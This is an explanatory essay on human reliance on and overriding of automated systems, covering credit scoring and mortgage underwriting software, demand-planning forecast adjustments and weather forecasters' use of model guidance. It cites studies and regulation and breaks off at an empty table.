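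The law then gave lenders another reason to use formulas. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, age and other characteristics in 1976. Under the Act's rules, a statistically sound scoring system may award points for age as long as it does not mark older applicants down for it, whereas a loan officer using judgment generally may not count age directly. Lenders must also give refused applicants specific reasons, which is easy with a scorecard because the lender can list the items on which the applicant lost the most points.

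### Mortgages after 1995

Mortgage lenders resisted credit scores for longer. Their loans were larger and more varied, and they let strengths in one part of an application make up for weaknesses in another. Experienced underwriters believed they were good at judging these trade-offs.

Mortgage lenders' first serious problem was a shortage of underwriters. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reports that interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993, homeowners rushed to refinance, and approved loans took an average of two months to close. Countrywide, a large lender, could not find enough qualified staff, and in 1993 it introduced a program that imitated the decisions of its expert underwriters.

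The bigger change came from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies created by Congress. They buy mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. On 11 July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders encouraging them to consider credit scores, and Fannie Mae did the same on 24 October. American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* reported that Freddie Mac wanted applicants with poor scores to get the most rigorous scrutiny.

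In the same year, both companies released software that evaluated the whole application, including the down payment and the borrower's debts. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector marked most loans either "accept" or "caution", and a person had to review those marked "caution". Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first applied the company's existing manual rules, while Loan Prospector used new rules based on statistics about past loans.

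Each company later reported what share of the mortgages it bought had gone through its own software. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) collects the figures from annual reports.

| Year | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

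Adoption was slow at first because the software was expensive and worked poorly with lenders' other systems. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and one early user told a trade journal, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective". Neither company accepted the other's decision, so a lender that wanted to compare their offers had to pay twice. When another refinancing boom came in 1998, many lenders used the software instead of hiring large numbers of underwriters, as they would once have done.

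The shares stopped rising at around 60%. Both companies had agreed to buy loans that some large lenders approved with other software, so the plateau did not mean that underwriters had taken the work back. By 2002 about two-thirds of all US home mortgages went through an automated system, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). In 2023 Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems alone handled around two-thirds.

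These figures count all loans sent to the software, including those that a person then had to review. The software also began to decide more cases by itself. Gates and colleagues, who worked for Freddie Mac, tested old and new versions of Loan Prospector on applications from 2002. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of applications from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83%. The share left for people to review therefore fell from almost half to about a sixth, without requiring any lender to change its policy on overrides.

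### Faster answers and bigger loans

The software changed the size of loans more than the speed of decisions, although lenders had expected it to save time. In *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (2025, revised 2026), Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separated the two effects by comparing the first users of the two systems. Both groups had automated, but only Loan Prospector's users had new lending rules. Lenders chose between the systems mostly based on which company they already sold their loans to, so the groups were otherwise reasonably comparable.

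Under the manual rules, a borrower's monthly debt payments usually had to stay below 36% of income. Loan Prospector sometimes accepted ratios as high as 72%, at first only for people with strengths such as a large down payment. Lenders that adopted it made about 10% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income, according to one study. The estimate in the study's 2024 draft was around 30%, so the result depends a good deal on the method.

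House prices also rose faster where Loan Prospector's first users had a larger market share. Each additional 4.4 percentage points of market share raised prices by about 1.8% over three years. Automation shortened the time from application to closing by only about four days, but refusals came about eleven days sooner.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that the spread of the new rules could account for a 16% rise in US house prices from 1993 to 2005. This assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones and that local effects add up nationally, and both assumptions are doubtful. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, agree that software largely replaced human assessment in the 1990s and allowed higher debts, but they argue that rising house prices caused the growth in mortgages in the 2000s,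 not the reverse. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this view assumes lenders adopted the software as soon as it came out, when most took several years.

Whichever side is right about prices, the software changed who decided how much debt was too much. Thousands of underwriters had each used some discretion in setting that limit. Now a few people at two companies could change it for most of the country by updating a program.

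### Why lenders cannot easily go back

A small lender with $10 million can make 40 loans of $250,000. If it sells them to Fannie Mae, it gets its money back and can make 40 more. But if an underwriter approves a family that the software did not accept, and Fannie Mae won't buy the loan, the lender has $250,000 tied up for as long as thirty years and bears any loss. Even if the underwriter is right about the family, the lender can afford very few such exceptions.

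Lenders have some room for judgment. They can try to show the loan's buyer that an applicant has strengths that make up for a weakness, or they can keep the loan themselves. About 20% of mortgages stay with banks and other institutions outside the main government-related programmes. But by the 1990s even lenders that kept their loans often followed Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, which the industry treated as a benchmark.

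Nothing similar stops a lender from being stricter than the software. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential data on applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that lenders often applied tougher standards than the software did, possibly because they feared having to take back loans that went bad. So contracts with loan buyers discourage lenders from approving applicants the software rejects (low-side overrides) much more than from rejecting applicants it accepts (high-side overrides). An applicant the software rejects therefore has little chance of being approved by an underwriter.

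A shortage of manual underwriting skills is another obstacle. National Mortgage News' *Improving underwriting will mean making inclusive automated models* quotes an industry executive who said that few good manual underwriters were left after the financial crisis, and reports that many younger underwriters have only worked with automated systems. This is one executive's impression, but it fits the pattern in cockpits, where new pilots learn the job with automation already in place.

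### Small-business loans

Lending to small businesses shows what can happen without a dominant loan buyer. Large US banks adopted scores for small-business loans during the 1990s, and some used them to approve or refuse loans automatically. Berger, Cowan and Frame surveyed community banks, which are small and local, in the mid-2000s and found that scoring was more common than they had expected. But most of the banks that used scoring looked at the owner's personal credit score rather than a score for the business, and these banks commonly treated it as one piece of information among several.

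Small businesses, such as a bakery and a building firm, differ from each other more than mortgage applicants do, and their accounts may be incomplete or out of date. A banker who has known the owner for years may know useful things that are not in any credit file. Community banks also tend to keep these loans rather than sell them, so they need to convince only themselves and their regulators that a loan is sound. They could therefore adopt scores and still let a banker make the final decision.

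### Do people improve on the score?

Gates and colleagues report a direct comparison of software and underwriters. It used nearly 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac had bought from one lender under an affordable-housing programme. Underwriters had assessed the loans in 1993 and 1994, and researchers later ran the same applications through the 1995 version of the Loan Prospector software. They checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind by 2001.

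| Assessment | Share of loans | Rate of serious late payment (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 24% | 0.21 |
| Only the software accepted | 21% | 0.21 |
| Only the underwriters accepted | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Neither accepted | 28% | 1.52 |

The underwriters' ratings differed from the software's on almost half the loans, and the software's were usually more accurate. Loans that only the underwriters rated favourably did no better than loans that neither did. Freddie Mac, which was selling the software, had an interest in this result, and the loans came from a single lender's special programme. The sample also leaves out everyone who never got a loan, so it cannot be used to assess how well either method judged them.

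Experiments avoid some of these problems. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams used an experiment at a US car lender that randomly assigned loan applications to a person or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit and had about 7% fewer defaults. It did about as well as people on simple, low-risk loans, and its advantage came from the riskier and more complicated ones, which lenders usually reserve for people.

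Scores can also make people better at their own work. Paravisini and Schoar ran a randomised trial with a Colombian bank that lent to small businesses. Loan officers visited applicants, and committees then decided on the loans. Committees that received a score decided more cases themselves instead of passing them to a manager, and lending became more profitable. Committees also worked harder when they only expected to see a score later, which suggests that part of the benefit came from knowing that someone could check their decisions against the score.

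Collins and colleagues studied who gains and loses from discretion, using 2,266 applications for home-improvement loans that one bank received in 1996. The bank used two scores along with human review and approved 52% of low- and moderate-income applicants and 76% of those with higher incomes, a gap of 23 percentage points. The researchers calculated that if the bank had refused the same number of people strictly by score, the gap would have been 11 points with a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records, but over 30 points with the bank's own scorecard. Human review could therefore look generous or harsh to poorer applicants, depending on which score it is compared with. The researchers had no data on repayment, so they could not tell which decisions were mistakes.

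NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* describes research on US mortgages from 2009 to 2015. Face-to-face lenders refused minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this research did not account for applicants' credit scores. When they included scores, debts and the software's recommendation, they found that lenders refused Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than similar white applicants in 2018 and 2019. A well-known study of Boston in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points.

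Discrimination may not explain all of even the 2-point gap. The gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at the strictest, whose loans also performed better than their recorded risk would predict. Bhutta and colleagues think strict lenders were partly reacting to real risks missing from the data, such as a lack of savings. Some high-side overrides may therefore have been good decisions for the lender, even though they disproportionately affected minority applicants.

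### What lenders did after 2008

The mortgage crisis gave lenders a strong reason to distrust their models, because millions of American borrowers defaulted, including many whose loans a computer had approved. If lenders were ever going to rely less on scores, they would probably have started then.

The software was only as reliable as the information people typed in, and Zhao, in *Underwriting*, describes brokers and lenders who exaggerated borrowers' incomes to get loans approved. Rajan, Seru and Vig found that as lenders sold more of their loans to investors, default models built on older loans increasingly underestimated losses. Lenders had stopped gathering information that investors could not see, such as whether a borrower's job was secure, so the same score now went with a riskier loan.

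Relying on a cut-off may also have made lenders less careful. Investors were more willing to buy loans to people who scored at least 620. Keys and colleagues studied loans with little proof of income and found that borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, although they should have been slightly safer. The likely explanation is that lenders checked applicants above the cut-off less closely. Researchers still dispute whether lenders did this because the loans were easier to sell or because they were following a rule of thumb from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

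Much of the worst lending was also a human choice. Lenders that specialized in high-risk borrowers had at first shown little interest in Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems, and executives decided to offer loans without checking incomes.

After the crash, lenders and loan buyers mostly kept the software but raised its standards. The average credit score on loans that Fannie Mae bought rose from 716 in 2007 to 761 in 2009. In December 2009, Fannie Mae raised the minimum score in Desktop Underwriter from 580 to 620. Courchane, Kiefer and Zorn (2013), in *Underwriting Standards, Loan Products and Performance*, note that the market for high-risk loans virtually disappeared, along with many of the products that had failed. In the scorecard example, this is like a lender keeping its scorecard but raising the cut-off from 568 to 600.

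Staff took on more work in one area, checking documents that proved income and savings. This made the software's information more reliable, but the software still made the decision. In July 2017 Fannie Mae removed a set of undisclosed allowances from Desktop Underwriter, so that it judged loans on statistical risk alone.

New regulation also made the software more important. From 2014, US lenders had to make a reasonable effort to establish that borrowers could repay, and they got legal protection for loans that met certain standards, including a cap on debt payments of 43% of income. Until the early 2020s, a loan above the cap could still qualify if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac was eligible to buy it. Lenders could show this with an approval from either company's software, so a private company's program could help determine whether a lender got legal protection.

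Lending standards loosened before 2008 and tightened afterwards, while reliance on automated underwriting stayed high. This looks like a ratchet, though an unusual one, because the companies that bought lenders' loans still required the models whether or not lenders trusted them. After the crisis, lenders depended more on those companies because private investors bought far fewer mortgages.

### Rights to a human decision

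The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, tries to limit this kind of reliance directly by giving people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then a person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse applicants with a low score. For years before the ruling, credit bureaus could argue that the rule did not apply to them because they only supplied a score and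 the bank made the decision.

The ruling makes the override rate legally important. A bank will struggle to claim that its staff make the decisions if they nearly always follow the score, but it has a stronger case if they weigh other evidence and sometimes depart from the score. European lenders therefore have a reason to keep some overrides, while American lenders have learned that each override could lead to a discrimination claim. The court did not say how often a bank must disagree with a score to avoid drawing strongly on it.

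A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court decided that the customer was entitled to a clear account of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A bare formula would not be enough, and a company that wants to protect trade secrets must let a court or regulator decide what to disclose.

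Newer EU rules go further. Since 20 November 2026, a revised directive on consumer credit has given applicants the right to a human review when a lender uses automated processing to judge whether they can repay. The directive does not cover ordinary mortgages. The EU's AI Act classes AI that scores creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

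A right to review may change few decisions, because refused applicants have to know about it and use it, and the reviewer may see the same score and face the same pressure to agree with it. But it gives lenders a reason to keep some staff who can judge an application, and the American mortgage market has been losing such staff.

Recent changes in the United States mostly concern which model lenders use and how they can be sued over it. In July 2025, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to the FICO score. That November, Fannie Mae dropped the minimum score of 620 from its underwriting program, Desktop Underwriter, which now weighs the score alongside other factors. The change removed a cut-off that people had set and left more of the decision to the program.

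Federal officials have also tried to end claims of "disparate impact", in which a lender can be liable for a neutral rule that excludes one group more than another without good reason. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to stop giving priority to such claims, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing them from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Treating similar applicants differently because of race, the main legal risk when lenders override scores, would remain illegal. The change would probably make lenders more willing to follow the score, since disparate impact is the main legal risk of doing so.

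In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would let people appeal an AI system's adverse decision to a human where feasible, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. Federal law entitles refused applicants to the reasons, but gives them no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

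## Demand planning: why managers keep changing the computer's forecast

Companies that make or sell goods have to estimate how much of each product customers will buy so that they can order materials, plan production and stock warehouses. Software has produced these estimates for decades, but planners are under much less pressure to accept them than lenders are to accept a credit score. No outside buyer insists on the computer's figure, and planners often have days to review it. Many planners have used that freedom to change most of the forecasts they receive.

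### The program and the meeting

A forecasting support system is software that produces a statistical forecast from past sales and lets the user change it. One common method, exponential smoothing, moves the previous forecast part of the way towards what customers actually bought. Suppose the program forecast 100 units for May, the company sold 120, and the program moves a fifth of the way. Its next forecast is

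**100 + 0.2 × (120 − 100) = 104**

With a setting this low, the program treats most of the jump in sales as chance. That is sensible in an ordinary month, but a sales manager might know about a price cut planned for June or a strike at a competitor's factory, and the program has no information about either.

Companies collect this knowledge in a monthly process called sales and operations planning. *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015), from the Lancaster Centre for Forecasting, describes how a planner starts from the statistical forecast and gathers information from sales, market research and logistics. Managers then agree on a final forecast and reconcile it with what the company can supply. People at the review meeting are supposed to add only what the program could not know, but according to the paper, the process also makes changes more common and gives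 judgment too much weight.

### Fifteen years at a pharmaceutical company

The company in Fildes and Goodwin's long study was the British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical group. It bought its forecasting program in about 1997. Before that, staff often forecast sales by laying a ruler on a printed graph. Middle managers chose the program by nine votes to one, mainly because it was easy to use. Marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts.

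When the researchers first visited in 2004, three logistics managers were using the program to forecast sales of about 350 products two months ahead. They had little training in it, and the company had lost the manual years before. They believed that a medicine's sales rise slowly as doctors start to prescribe it, level off, and fall once the patent expires, but the program could draw only straight trend lines. So they shortened the sales history it used, sometimes to just six months, until the line fitted better. If the line still looked wrong, they dragged it into place with the mouse.

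They then reviewed these baseline forecasts in 17 meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. Product managers were supposed to contribute news about their markets. But at one meeting about a human medicine, the participants tried to explain every movement in the last three months of the sales graph. One person explained a good November by saying that sales were always better that month, then remembered that they hadn't been the year before.

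Fildes and Goodwin checked 3,264 forecasts for 136 products from 2003 and 2004. The baselines that managers had redrawn by hand had a median error of 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for automatic forecasts that the researchers simulated with similar software. The company's own program may have been slightly more accurate than the simulation, which had only two years of sales to work from. The redrawing therefore barely improved accuracy and may even have reduced it.

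The review meetings then changed 62.3% of the baselines. This second round was more useful, as the median error fell from 17.3% to 14.3%. The starting error was higher than 14.5%, probably because managers chose products that were harder to forecast. But only 51.3% of the changed forecasts became more accurate.

Analysts measure the benefit of such changes by forecast value added, the percentage by which a person's changes reduce the error of the machine's forecast:

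**forecast value added = (1 − error after the change ÷ error before it) × 100%**

Forecast value added is 10% if the average error falls from 50 units to 45, and −10% if it rises to 55. At the pharmaceutical company it was 5.2% overall, but it differed greatly between raised and lowered forecasts.

| Direction | All changes | Changes under 10% | Changes of 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | −10.7% | −10.6% | −2.8% |
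| Downward | +20.1% | +3.4% | +25.1% |

### Why the practice lasted

The managers knew that forecasting took too much time. They had set up an official project to improve it, which is partly why they let the researchers in. Yet nobody in the meetings suggested replacing the program or using it differently.

Managers changed the forecasts partly because they did not accept how much of the movement in sales was random. A product manager's job was to understand the market, so it was hard to admit to not knowing why sales had fallen in October. Managers could also foresee some events that the program could not, such as the result of a tender. When the program failed to predict those events, they trusted it less in ordinary months too, which is an example of algorithm aversion.

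The arrangement also suited nearly everyone. Product managers could show their expertise and nudge forecasts in their own favour. Logistics managers could present baselines that looked credible to their colleagues. Senior managers believed that the "System forecasts", as the company called them, came from advanced software. Letting customers redraw the forecasts was cheaper for the software's vendor than modelling product life cycles, and customers who had changed a forecast were less likely to blame the program for errors. Even the straight trend lines were useful, because they gave managers an excuse to step in. When a researcher suggested software that could follow a life cycle, the managers were sceptical.

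This account of people's motives is an interpretation of interviews and meetings at a single company. But it is supported by the fact that, without a record of the program's original forecasts, nobody there could have shown that the changes were a waste of time.

In 2011 the parent group set up a central team to coordinate forecasts that its regional businesses had been producing in many different ways. In 2013 the group adopted SAP software for all of these businesses, and the British subsidiary stopped using its old program in 2015. The group wanted standard software and did not test whether SAP's forecasts were more accurate than the alternatives.

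The new system stopped managers from altering the program's settings, but they could still change the final figure. A manager who led the switch estimated that judgment contributed 30% of the forecast for established products and 50% for new ones. He also thought that average error had fallen by about 7 percentage points, though the company had no data to confirm it. So after almost twenty years and a complete change of software, reliance on the computer had stalled, with managers still able to override its forecasts.

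### Thirty years of surveys

Surveys suggest that other companies behaved similarly. *Forecasting Practices in US Corporations* (Sanders and Manrodt, 1994), a survey of 500 companies, found that managers knew more about statistical methods than in the past but did not use them more. Most also preferred forecasts biased in the direction their employer rewarded. *Forecasting Software in Practice* (Sanders and Manrodt, 2003), a survey of 240 US companies, found that only 10.8% used commercial forecasting packages, while 48% used spreadsheets. Those with commercial packages had the smallest errors, but companies that forecast well may be more likely to buy one.

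In *Against your better judgment?*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) asked forecasters what share of their forecasts came from each of four methods. The final sample was 149 people. The Lancaster Centre for Forecasting later repeated the question and published interim results from 41 people.

| How people produced the forecast | 2007 survey | Later survey, interim results |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment alone | 25% | 14% |
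| Statistical method alone | 25% | 30% |
| Average of a statistical and a judgmental forecast | 17% | 19% |
| Statistical forecast, adjusted by a person | 34% | 37% |

These answers give a rough estimate of effective reliance, the share of all forecasts that came from a statistical method and were left unchanged. In 2007, forecasters used a statistical method for about 75% of forecasts and altered or averaged the result in about 67% of those, leaving 25% of all forecasts unchanged. In the later survey, they used one for 86% and altered 65% of those, leaving 30%. The software had spread, but its users were nearly as likely as before to change its forecasts.

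Neither sample is large enough to show a small trend. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 30 percentage points, the margin of uncertainty on the change between the surveys would be about 10 points either way. The fall in forecasts made by judgment alone is about that size, and the rise in adjusted forecasts, from 34% to 37%, is much smaller. When Fildes and Petropoulos published the later survey with 47 respondents, the share made by judgment alone was about 16% instead of 14%, so six extra people were enough to move it by 2 points. They warn that surveys of this kind are usually too small and unscientific to support firm conclusions.

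Nearly all of the first 120 respondents in 2007 were attending conferences for forecasters, so they were probably more interested in statistical methods than most planners.

Many planners did not know whether their changes helped. Weather forecasters routinely learn how their forecasts turned out, but only 44% of the planners in the final 2007 sample said they reviewed whether their adjustments improved accuracy. In the earlier sample of 120, only 3.8% of the planners who reviewed their adjustments thought these changes made forecasts worse on average. Senior managers also changed forecasts, according to 57% of respondents, and in 29% of cases they did so without consulting the forecaster.

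Requiring people to give a written reason for each change to a forecast can prevent many unnecessary changes. In an experiment that Goodwin published in 2000, this requirement reduced the share of forecasts that people changed unnecessarily from 85% to 35%, and their median error fell from 10.0% to 3.6%. The requirement may be less effective in an office than in a laboratory. Most of the surveyed companies said they recorded reasons, but the records that Fildes and Goodwin saw were often in unintelligible shorthand.

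### Do the changes improve accuracy?

Companies' own records of what planners changed are better evidence than surveys. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually helped, particularly if the cut was large.

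The pooled data show little sign that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond more to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. However, a procedure that corrected the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them, so a company can get more from its planners' judgment while still letting them adjust forecasts.

Optimism probably explains much of why raising forecasts improves accuracy less than lowering them. Sales staff tend to be enthusiastic about promotions they have planned, and a planner needs a good reason to forecast disappointing sales. In Fildes and Goodwin's study of four companies, more than a third of the upward changes at the three manufacturers should have been downward ones. Together, the manufacturers' changes reduced average error by 3.6 percentage points. Blocking every upward change and keeping the downward ones would have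 reduced it by over 20 points.

Banning managers' changes would still be a mistake for some products, since a big promotion does raise sales. How much judgment helps also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplied to a large Chinese online retailer. Human involvement helped most with distant forecasts of fairly predictable demand and least with near-term forecasts of very uncertain demand, where people are most likely to see a pattern in recent swings in sales.

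### Accuracy and profit

Companies forecast to make money, and a less accurate forecast can sometimes lead to a better decision. Running out of a product that earns a large profit may cost far more than storing a few extra, so a planner can be right to raise its forecast even if sales turn out lower. Three field experiments measured profit or revenue directly.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer. An algorithm picked slow-selling products for stores to drop, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and the algorithm's in others, across more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the buyers made 5.77% less profit. But for products new to the market, the buyers' decisions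 raised profit by more than 23%. An algorithm has no sales history to use for new products, but buyers can ask suppliers how well those products are selling elsewhere.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report another experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Merchants at a chain selling spare parts could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to decide what to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with no human changes.

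The 24 merchants changed the forecasts for around 80% of established products, according to figures in Kesavan and colleagues' appendix. But about two-thirds of the profit gain came from the tenth of products with the highest gross margins (sales multiplied by profit per item), and nearly all the rest came from the next tenth. For some low-margin products, the changes reduced profit. Improved accuracy was a poor guide to where profit rose. The changes increased profit more on products from large suppliers than from small ones, but did not measurably improve accuracy for either group.

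The two experiments' results probably differ partly because people had different amounts of control. The buyers could reject the algorithm's decision outright, while the merchants supplied a piece of information that the algorithm weighed against costs and stock. In both experiments, human judgment was most valuable for new products.

The third experiment concerned prices at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, where an algorithm sets most discounts but managers can cut prices further. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, first blocked only the managers' changes that a formula predicted would do badly, and profit rose. In a larger trial, with 650,000 products in eight countries, they blocked all the managers' changes. Revenue fell, and profit did not change significantly. The good and bad changes seem to have roughly cancelled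 out. A company could therefore do better by screening its managers' changes than by accepting or banning them all, though the changes would then take effect only if they passed a program's check.

### Does volume end overriding?

Planners override a much smaller share of the computer's forecasts when they have many to check. For example, a European grocery retailer's AI system produced 30 million forecasts in 2019, one for each product, store and day. Planners changed roughly 5% of them, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, the German business school KLU's account of the research.

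| Company | Workload | Share that people changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts chain | 17,476 products, 24 merchants | About 80% of established products |
| Pharmaceutical company | About 350 products a month, three logistics managers and 17 meetings | 62% of baselines |
| British retailer in the 2007 study | 26,000 forecasts a week, four forecasters | About 8% |
| Zalando | Product categories averaging 39,000 items | About 7% of daily prices |
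| European grocer | 30 million forecasts in a year | About 5% |

Changing forecasts as often as the pharmaceutical managers did would have been very expensive for the grocer. At one minute each, changing 62% of its 30 million forecasts would have taken about 310,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 180 people.

Trust was probably not the main reason for the low figure, because the grocer's planners were not content with the forecasts they did look at. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) found that price, freshness and discounts strongly influenced which forecasts planners changed. Planners often made large increases, which were frequently inaccurate, and less often made large cuts, which were generally better. They tended to adjust for weather or discounts that the AI had already taken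 into account. Only half of their changes improved the forecast, about the same share as at the pharmaceutical company fifteen years earlier. When planners had information the AI lacked, such as news of a local event, the chance of an improvement rose above 70%.

Differences other than volume could also explain why planners at some companies change more forecasts than planners at others. A grocer's forecast for one product in one shop tomorrow matters much less than a drug company's forecast for a whole country, so there is less reason to check it. The grocer's software was also newer and probably better. Still, workload fits the pattern better than the age of the technology does, since the British retailer's planners changed few forecasts in the 2000s, with much older software, and the spare-parts merchants changed most of theirs more recently.

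People also override a smaller share of decisions when there are more of them, but 5% of 30 million is still 1.5 million changes a year. They concentrate their changes on what matters most to them. The 7% of prices that Zalando's managers changed accounted for about 15% of the company's revenue.

A company can come to rely more on its software even if no planner trusts it more. If the company starts forecasting each shop separately, or each day instead of each month, the number of forecasts grows far faster than the number of planners, so planners won't check most of the new ones.

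### Forecasts labelled as AI

Planners may accept fewer forecasts, at least for a time, when a company introduces AI. In earlier experiments, people changed a forecast more if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert, even though the forecasts were identical. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) compared reactions to an algorithm described as AI and one described as a traditional statistical model. They ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching from a traditional model to an AI system.

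In both settings, people reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when the forecasts came from AI. McKinley and colleagues think this is because people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. At the retailer, planners also made larger changes to the AI system's forecasts overall, according to the study's abstract. That result is harder to interpret than the laboratory ones, because the retailer changed the label, the software and the planners' routine at the same time. Planners who had learned how the old model tended to behave would have had to learn this afresh for any replacement.

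This reaction may not last. People made smaller changes to the forecasts as an algorithm's performance improved, whichever kind of algorithm it was. Planners apparently notice when their software gets better, even if they have good reasons to keep adjusting it, as those at the pharmaceutical company did.

AI may also take over the job of adjusting forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, revise the statistical forecast instead of the planner. The model can make only certain kinds of changes and must support each one with evidence, which few of the planners in these studies had to do. A company that adopted this approach could still change most of its baseline forecasts, with its planners making very few of the changes.

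## Weather forecasting: what forecasters still add as models improve

Weather forecasters find out within days whether their changes to a computer's forecasts helped, while business planners often made such changes for years without finding out. Since 1966 the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, has scored the temperature and rain forecasts from its local offices. It compares them with its "guidance", the forecasts it sends those offices as a starting point. Both sets of forecasts cover the same places and hours, so the difference in their scores measures how much the local forecasters add.

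At first, people at a national centre produced the guidance too. The agency switched to computer-made guidance for temperature in 1970 and for rain in 1972, according to Dallavalle and Dagostaro's *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*. It kept its local forecasters, who still issued the public forecasts.

Local forecasters see the guidance before they make their own forecasts, so the scores measure what a person adds to the machine's forecast, not how a person working alone compares with the machine. The scores could hold steady even if forecasters were losing the ability to work without the guidance.

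### How the machine makes a forecast

A numerical weather model starts from the atmosphere's current state, including pressure, wind and temperature, and solves physical equations to predict how it will change. It makes these calculations at grid points that may be many miles apart, so it can miss local features such as a valley that traps cold air.

A second program can correct for this. In Model Output Statistics (MOS), which the Weather Service was using widely by 1973, analysts compare a model's past output with the weather that followed at a particular place, then derive equations that turn new output into a local forecast. The equations can also predict things the model may not produce directly, such as the chance of rain.

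A simpler method applies exponential smoothing to the model's own errors. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), describe how their national forecasting centre did this for temperature. The centre moved its estimate of the model's bias 2% of the way towards each new error. If the model has been running 3 degrees too warm and is 5 degrees too warm today, the estimate rises to 3.04 degrees, which the program subtracts from the next forecast. Such corrections work well for recurring errors but less well in unusual weather, because there are few past cases to learn from.

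### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, who ran scientific services for the Weather Service's western region, worried about how good guidance would affect forecasters. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977), he wrote that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, "put this into words, and go home", as many already did. He called the habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. Meteorologists remembered the phrase, and Doswell was still quoting the passage in *Chuck Doswell comments* (Doswell, 2011).

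Snellman favoured automation, but he objected to managers who wanted forecasters to concentrate on the first few hours and leave the rest to the guidance. Forecasters also had little reason to disagree with the guidance, because their superiors usually criticised them if they departed from it and were wrong, but seldom praised them if they were right. He doubted that someone who accepted the guidance every ordinary day could do well without it in an emergency, any more than an athlete who never practised could win an important game.

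In December 1975, Snellman's region tried to remedy this by scoring each office's rain forecasts against MOS and circulating a weekly ranking. That winter the region's forecasters issued their best rain forecasts to date, and for the later part of the forecast they improved on the guidance by more than ever before. The evidence comes from a single winter with no comparison group, and Snellman wanted the contest to succeed, but the results suggest forecasters had been adding less than they could.

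He also found that the agency's usual scores did not always reflect what forecasters were good at. From March to September 1976, forecasters at 16 airports correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS. Low cloud matters a great deal to pilots, but forecasters and MOS scored about the same under the standard method.

### Four decades of scores

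Forecasters' advantage over the guidance shrank quickly in the 1970s. National Weather Service (1981) figures show by what percentage local offices improved on it.

| Year from April | Temperature, first 12 hours | Temperature, third 12 hours | Rain, first 12 hours | Rain, third 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
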